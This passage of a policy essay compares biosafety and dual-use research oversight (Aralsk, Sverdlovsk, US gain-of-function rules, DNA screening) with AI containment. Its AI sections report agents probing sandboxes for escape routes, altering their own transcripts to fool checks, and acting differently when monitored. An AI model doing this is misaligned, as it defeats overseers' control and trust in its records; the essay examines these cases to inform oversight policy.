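These numbers reflect governments' preferences, which may depend as much on where scientists want to live as on safety. Stephen Morse (2025), in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, warns that an accidental or deliberate release in a city could be a serious problem, and that several countries building high-containment laboratories score poorly on safety and security. We can't infer much from a well-run laboratory in Boston about one in a country with few inspectors. The total also covers different dangers. Being near a city hospital may matter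 more than being far from people if a virus spreads only through close contact. The case for distance is much stronger for a new strain of influenza that spreads before people feel ill, provided that the staff don't commute home to a city every evening.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

In 2023, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, so that more dangerous models would require stricter safeguards. It did not make any rule about how far a model should be from a city. Hendrycks and colleagues did recommend remote data centres, but they took that idea from missile silos.

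Distance slows a pathogen because it needs hosts, which take time to travel. But a signal in an optical fibre covers 10,000 kilometres in about a twentieth of a second, so an AI agent in a desert data centre can reach a company in Boston almost as quickly as an agent next door. If an agent can do harm only through a network, the equivalent of putting it on Plum Island is running it on a computer with no network connection.

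Even then, the comparison with the island is useful, because people and supplies still cross the water. The National Research Council agreed in 2010 that the virus would most likely leave the Kansas building on a contaminated object after someone made a mistake. Software can leave an air-gapped computer in a similar way, on a thumb drive. NIH found that commuters would connect a laboratory in Peterborough, a quiet town, to busier places, much as a single package service connected OpenAI's sandboxes to the internet.

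The comparison between pathogens and AI is weaker after an escape. Officials can contain an outbreak by tracing infected animals, stopping livestock from moving and killing whole herds, but they cannot contain stolen model weights in the same way, because a thief can hide a perfect copy on any large disk. However, a company can sometimes stop an escaped agent faster than a vet can stop an outbreak, if the agent still depends on a model running on the company's own computers.

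Unlike a virus, an AI agent can also search for a way out. The virus at Pirbright escaped because a drain happened to leak, and repairing the drain would have closed that route. OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses, and they had found a new one two days after the company rebuilt its package service. A laboratory's long safety record is some evidence of its future safety as long as the building and the work stay much the same, but a sandbox's record of holding weaker agents for years may be much less reliable evidence of whether it will hold the next one.

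## Oversight of biological research that could be misused

The Soviet Union secretly tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, a site as remote as opponents of Boston's laboratory wanted. For years, Soviet officials hid the likely causes of a 1971 smallpox outbreak in a nearby port and a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States has since tried to keep reviewers informed about dual-use research, mainly by attaching conditions to federal funding. Dual-use research is done for good purposes, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm.

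### Smallpox at Aralsk, 1971

In August 1971, a 24-year-old fisheries scientist returned to Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people, from a research voyage around the Aral Sea. She developed a fever and a rash, and her younger brother fell ill about two weeks later. Ten people caught smallpox. A 23-year-old woman and two babies, all unvaccinated, died. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes a translation of the secret Soviet medical report on the outbreak and an analysis by the physician Alan Zelicoff.

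Doctors took about six weeks to recognise the disease. Officials then vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the city. They did not tell the World Health Organization, although international agreement required them to. The outbreak became public 30 years later, when Pyotr Burgasov, formerly the Soviet Union's chief sanitary physician, described it to a Moscow newspaper in November 2001. At about the same time, a Kazakh scientist gave the medical report to American researchers.

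Secrecy may not explain the six weeks. Yugoslavia took about as long to recognise smallpox in 1972, after a pilgrim brought it back from Iraq, because its doctors hadn't seen the disease for decades. But someone at the Soviet test site could have warned doctors in the region to look out for smallpox, which nobody in Yugoslavia could have done.

The Soviet report suggested that the scientist had caught the virus at a port her ship visited, but she told Zelicoff by telephone in 2002 that women had not been allowed to leave the ship. Burgasov instead said that the military had exploded 400 grams of a smallpox preparation on the island, and that the ship had come within 15 kilometres of it when it was supposed to stay at least 40 kilometres away. The ship probably passed the island around July 30. Smallpox usually takes about 13 days to produce symptoms, which fits the scientist's memory of falling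 ill on August 11 or 12.

Burgasov is a poor witness because he wrongly said that everyone the scientist infected had died, and he had earlier promoted a false explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The experts whose commentaries appeared with Tucker and Zilinskas' work disagreed with one another. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist, found the circumstantial evidence for a weapons test compelling. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist, did not rule out that she was infected in a port. He pointed out that dates in the Soviet report conflict and that, according to the report, a friend of hers fell ill a day before she did.

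A test on the island still seems the most likely source. Zelicoff also suggested that the strain was unusually deadly or could resist the vaccine, but this has much less support. D. A. Henderson, who had led the global campaign to eradicate smallpox, rejected the idea because ten cases are too few to judge and most of the vaccinated adults had received a single dose in childhood. Vaccination also helped end the outbreak.

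### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, dozens of residents died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people with a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the outbreak to an airborne release from Compound 19. They visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and used family interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a government list of the dead to work out where patients had been in early April 1979. Of the 66 they could place, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres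 away.

Five victims were army reservists whose classes beside the compound had begun on April 2. The city's airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely later in the month. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern.

The same group's earlier experience shows the risk of relying on selected evidence. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, and several of the future investigators found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. METR's and Redwood's investigators had a similar problem with the first transcripts OpenAI selected for them.

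Meselson and colleagues identified 66 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article that put it as high as a thousand. The cemetery section for the victims had 66 markers, 61 of them with names on the government list, so a toll of a thousand is hard to believe. However, Meselson's team did not interview anyone inside Compound 19 and may have missed some military deaths.

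Nobody outside the facility has established what its staff were doing that day. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later defected, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Estimates of the amount released range from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how many spores are assumed to kill a person.

The military's secrecy probably increased the number of deaths. At least 21 people had died by April 11, when tests confirmed anthrax, according to dates collected by Meselson and colleagues. Health workers gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households and searched for contaminated meat. Fatal cases most often began nine or ten days after exposure, so a prompt warning from the military would have given doctors about a week to treat people downwind before most victims fell ill. About 7,000 people lived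 in the main danger zone, few enough to reach in that time.

### From the bird flu papers to the 2024 policy

In 2011, two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States and Japan, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would show which changes to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that a virus might escape or that the papers would help someone make a weapon. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions.

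By then the viruses already existed, so the board could affect only what other people learned about them. Journals were not well prepared to act as a safeguard either. Morse cites a 2011 survey in which only 12 of 155 journals had a written policy on dual-use research. Over the next few years, the government moved its reviews to earlier stages of research.

| Date | What the policy covered | Who reviewed the work |
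|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federally funded projects with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The agencies paying for them |
| September 2014 | Work with the same 15 at institutions receiving federal life-science funds | A committee at the institution, with the agency |
| October 2014 | Some experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Nobody, as the government paused new funding |
| December 2017 | Health department funding for work that could create a pandemic pathogen | A department panel, before funding |
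| May 2024 | Federally funded work with a wider range of pathogens | The researcher, the institution and the agency, with a further review of the riskiest work |

A list is easy to apply, but a dangerous project can involve something that isn't on it. Neither the SARS virus nor mousepox was among the 15 listed. Scientists trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice had unexpectedly made mousepox deadlier, even to immunised mice. Reviewers who read only the plan for that project might well have approved it, so reviewers also need to hear about surprising results.

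### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy took effect on May 6, 2025, a day after President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties. It gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research.

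On July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, the U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. Work that "could potentially" produce such a result may go ahead if a new independent body finds that it falls outside the ban.

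Whether many projects can continue will depend on whether their risk is classed as substantial or potential. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Other critics object to the ban itself. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts warn that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

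The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish guidance. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives 120 days for guidance and 90 days to set up the independent body. Research that NIH has flagged stays paused until the guidance and the independent body are both in place.

### Institutional review and its gap

The researcher must first state in writing whether a project might be dangerous. If it might, a committee of at least five experts, chosen by the institution, weighs the risks and benefits and helps write a safety plan. The funding agency checks the researcher's statement, and the independent body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If work under way turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report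 it can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The people closest to the work understand it best, but they also want the grant. The policy bars committee members from reviewing research in which they have a conflict of interest, yet the institution that appoints them still benefits if the project goes ahead. To catch false or mistaken statements, the independent body may audit up to 25% of those declaring a project harmless each year. If a laboratory wrongly declared five projects harmless, the chance that auditors would examine at least one of them would be

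1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 0.76

At an audit rate of 5%, the chance would be only about 23%. Auditors also have to recognise the danger, which will be hard if the definition is unclear.

Older committees at the same institutions review laboratory safety, and NIH requires them for work with genetically modified material at institutions it funds. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending that oversight to other biological hazards, including natural pathogens. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), current rules require institutions to report possible exposures in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories immediately, and the public can request the reports. The proposal would also require each institution to keep an up-to-date list of committee members on its website.

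All these duties apply only to institutions that receive federal life-science funds, which must also report dangerous privately funded work to their main funding agency every year. Other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Morse notes that government now supplies less than half of life-science funding, and that an American drug company paid scientists to construct horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus.

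The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to propose a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. The July 2026 policy says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need further action by Congress, and leaves other options to a working group. Congress already regulates privately funded laboratories through a separate federal programme, which requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections. The programme regulates the possession of listed pathogens more thoroughly than the creation of new ones.

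### A second person or a camera

A committee can approve a safe plan without knowing whether a scientist follows it. In 2008, US investigators said that an army scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. Officials then considered a two-person rule for BSL-4 laboratories, under which nobody could work alone.

The directors of all the major US BSL-4 laboratories opposed the two-person security rule. In *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (2009), LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues explain that two or more people usually work near each other anyway, so the rule would mainly affect evenings, weekends and jobs that ran late, when someone would have to put on a protective suit just to watch. They argue that an observer with no other task would add distraction and time pressure, both known causes of mistakes. They still wanted a second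 person present for training, working with animals, climbing ladders and moving heavy objects.

They preferred cameras for security. Staff can watch several rooms from outside, and recordings can be kept indefinitely. Electronic freezer locks record who opened each freezer, so if a sample goes missing, an investigator can compare that record with the video.

The directors would have had to pay for the extra staff, and they did not compare accident rates with and without the rule. Their argument is convincing on safety but weaker on sabotage. A camera may show a scientist filling a tube but not what is in it, while a colleague at the next bench may know that the experiment doesn't call for that step. But a colleague can be deceived or persuaded to help. The accused scientist had worked with anthrax in a BSL-3 laboratory, so a rule limited to BSL-4 would not have applied to him.

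### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from companies. A company can compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. This can catch a customer even if they have no federal grant, review committee or supervisor.

US guidance in 2010 asked gene synthesis companies to screen orders voluntarily. Members of the main industry group, which Morse says has about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, agreed to check every order. But a malicious customer can choose a company outside the group, so their chance of being checked could be lower than 80%. Small machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory are another weakness, because the manufacturer may screen the buyer but not everything the buyer later makes.

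Screening DNA orders works better for known dangers than for new ones, and each company sees only its own orders. Sharing records could reveal a suspicious pattern across companies, but customers would worry about exposing their commercial secrets. Legitimate vaccine researchers order some of the same sequences as an attacker would, so someone has to judge the customer as well as the DNA.

A framework issued in 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the 2025 order called for a revised version within 90 days that included ways to enforce it. But the requirement applies only to purchases by federally funded researchers. A company that wants their business has a good reason to screen, but one that sells only to private customers can still decline to screen.

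### Whether strict rules push work out of sight

Critics of bans often argue that the work will continue somewhere with less oversight. Whether that makes a ban harmful depends on how much work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes. Suppose a rule stops a share s of risky projects and drives a share m elsewhere, where each is k times as dangerous as before. If the remaining projects are unaffected, the rule reduces the total danger as long as

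k < 1 + s/m

If 30 projects out of 100 stop and ten move, the rule helps unless the ten that move become more than four times as dangerous. If ten stop and 30 move, that threshold falls to about 1.3 times.

Soviet history offers some support for the critics. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons programme and placed much of it inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug-research organisation. The treaty had no effective system for checking compliance, and it may have led the Soviets to disguise the programme better. But it did not create their habit of secrecy. Soviet officials hid the outbreak at Aralsk in 1971, when international law did not yet forbid developing or testing biological weapons.

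A military programme is also a poor guide to how university scientists behave, because they usually want to publish. After the H5N1 dispute, leading influenza researchers openly paused the disputed experiments for about a year. A university that depends on federal grants would risk far more than one project by hiding banned work. These are reasons to expect little hidden work at universities, though hidden work is hard to count.

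The critics' argument is stronger for private companies and foreign laboratories, which can get money elsewhere. The horsepox project shows that private sponsors will pay for such work, though it isn't evidence that the rules are why the project was privately funded. The 2026 policy also bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern. If a laboratory there finds another sponsor, American agencies lose the reports that came with their grants.

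These are better arguments for extending the rules to privately funded work than for dropping them. Penalties should also leave people with a reason to report mistakes. A researcher who reports a surprising result within a day already has to stop work. If officials routinely punished such researchers too, others might avoid looking closely at their own results.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The 2026 policy does little about AI itself. Purely computational research remains permitted unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

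Tying oversight to grants would work even less well for AI than for biology, because private companies build the leading models with their own money. State laws that apply to large developers avoid this problem, though companies can still keep much of their internal work secret.

The lesson from Sverdlovsk about warning people applies more directly to AI. Doctors there knew they were treating anthrax but did not know where it came from, so they protected the wrong group. A company that loses control of an AI agent may be the only one that knows which systems the agent was attacking or which passwords it had found. Warning possible victims early could help them even before the company understands what went wrong.

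Outsiders may find an AI accident harder to reconstruct than the 1979 anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk. The KGB could take hospital records, but it did not remove the graves, the airport's weather data or all the pathologists' notes. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) could still study the bacterium's genes 37 years later, in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. The best evidence of what an AI agent did is often a log that its operator controls and can delete.

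Screening DNA orders has no close equivalent for model weights, because people can copy weights without ordering them from a supplier who could refuse. Checks on chip sales are more similar to DNA screening.

Pathogens also behave the same way whether or not a camera is on, but an AI agent, like a scientist in the laboratory, can change its behaviour when it expects to be monitored. OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts because they expected someone to check them. Unlike laboratory directors, developers can run many copies of the same model, tell only some of them about the monitoring and compare what they do. The comparison will mislead developers if the other copies suspect that someone is watching anyway.
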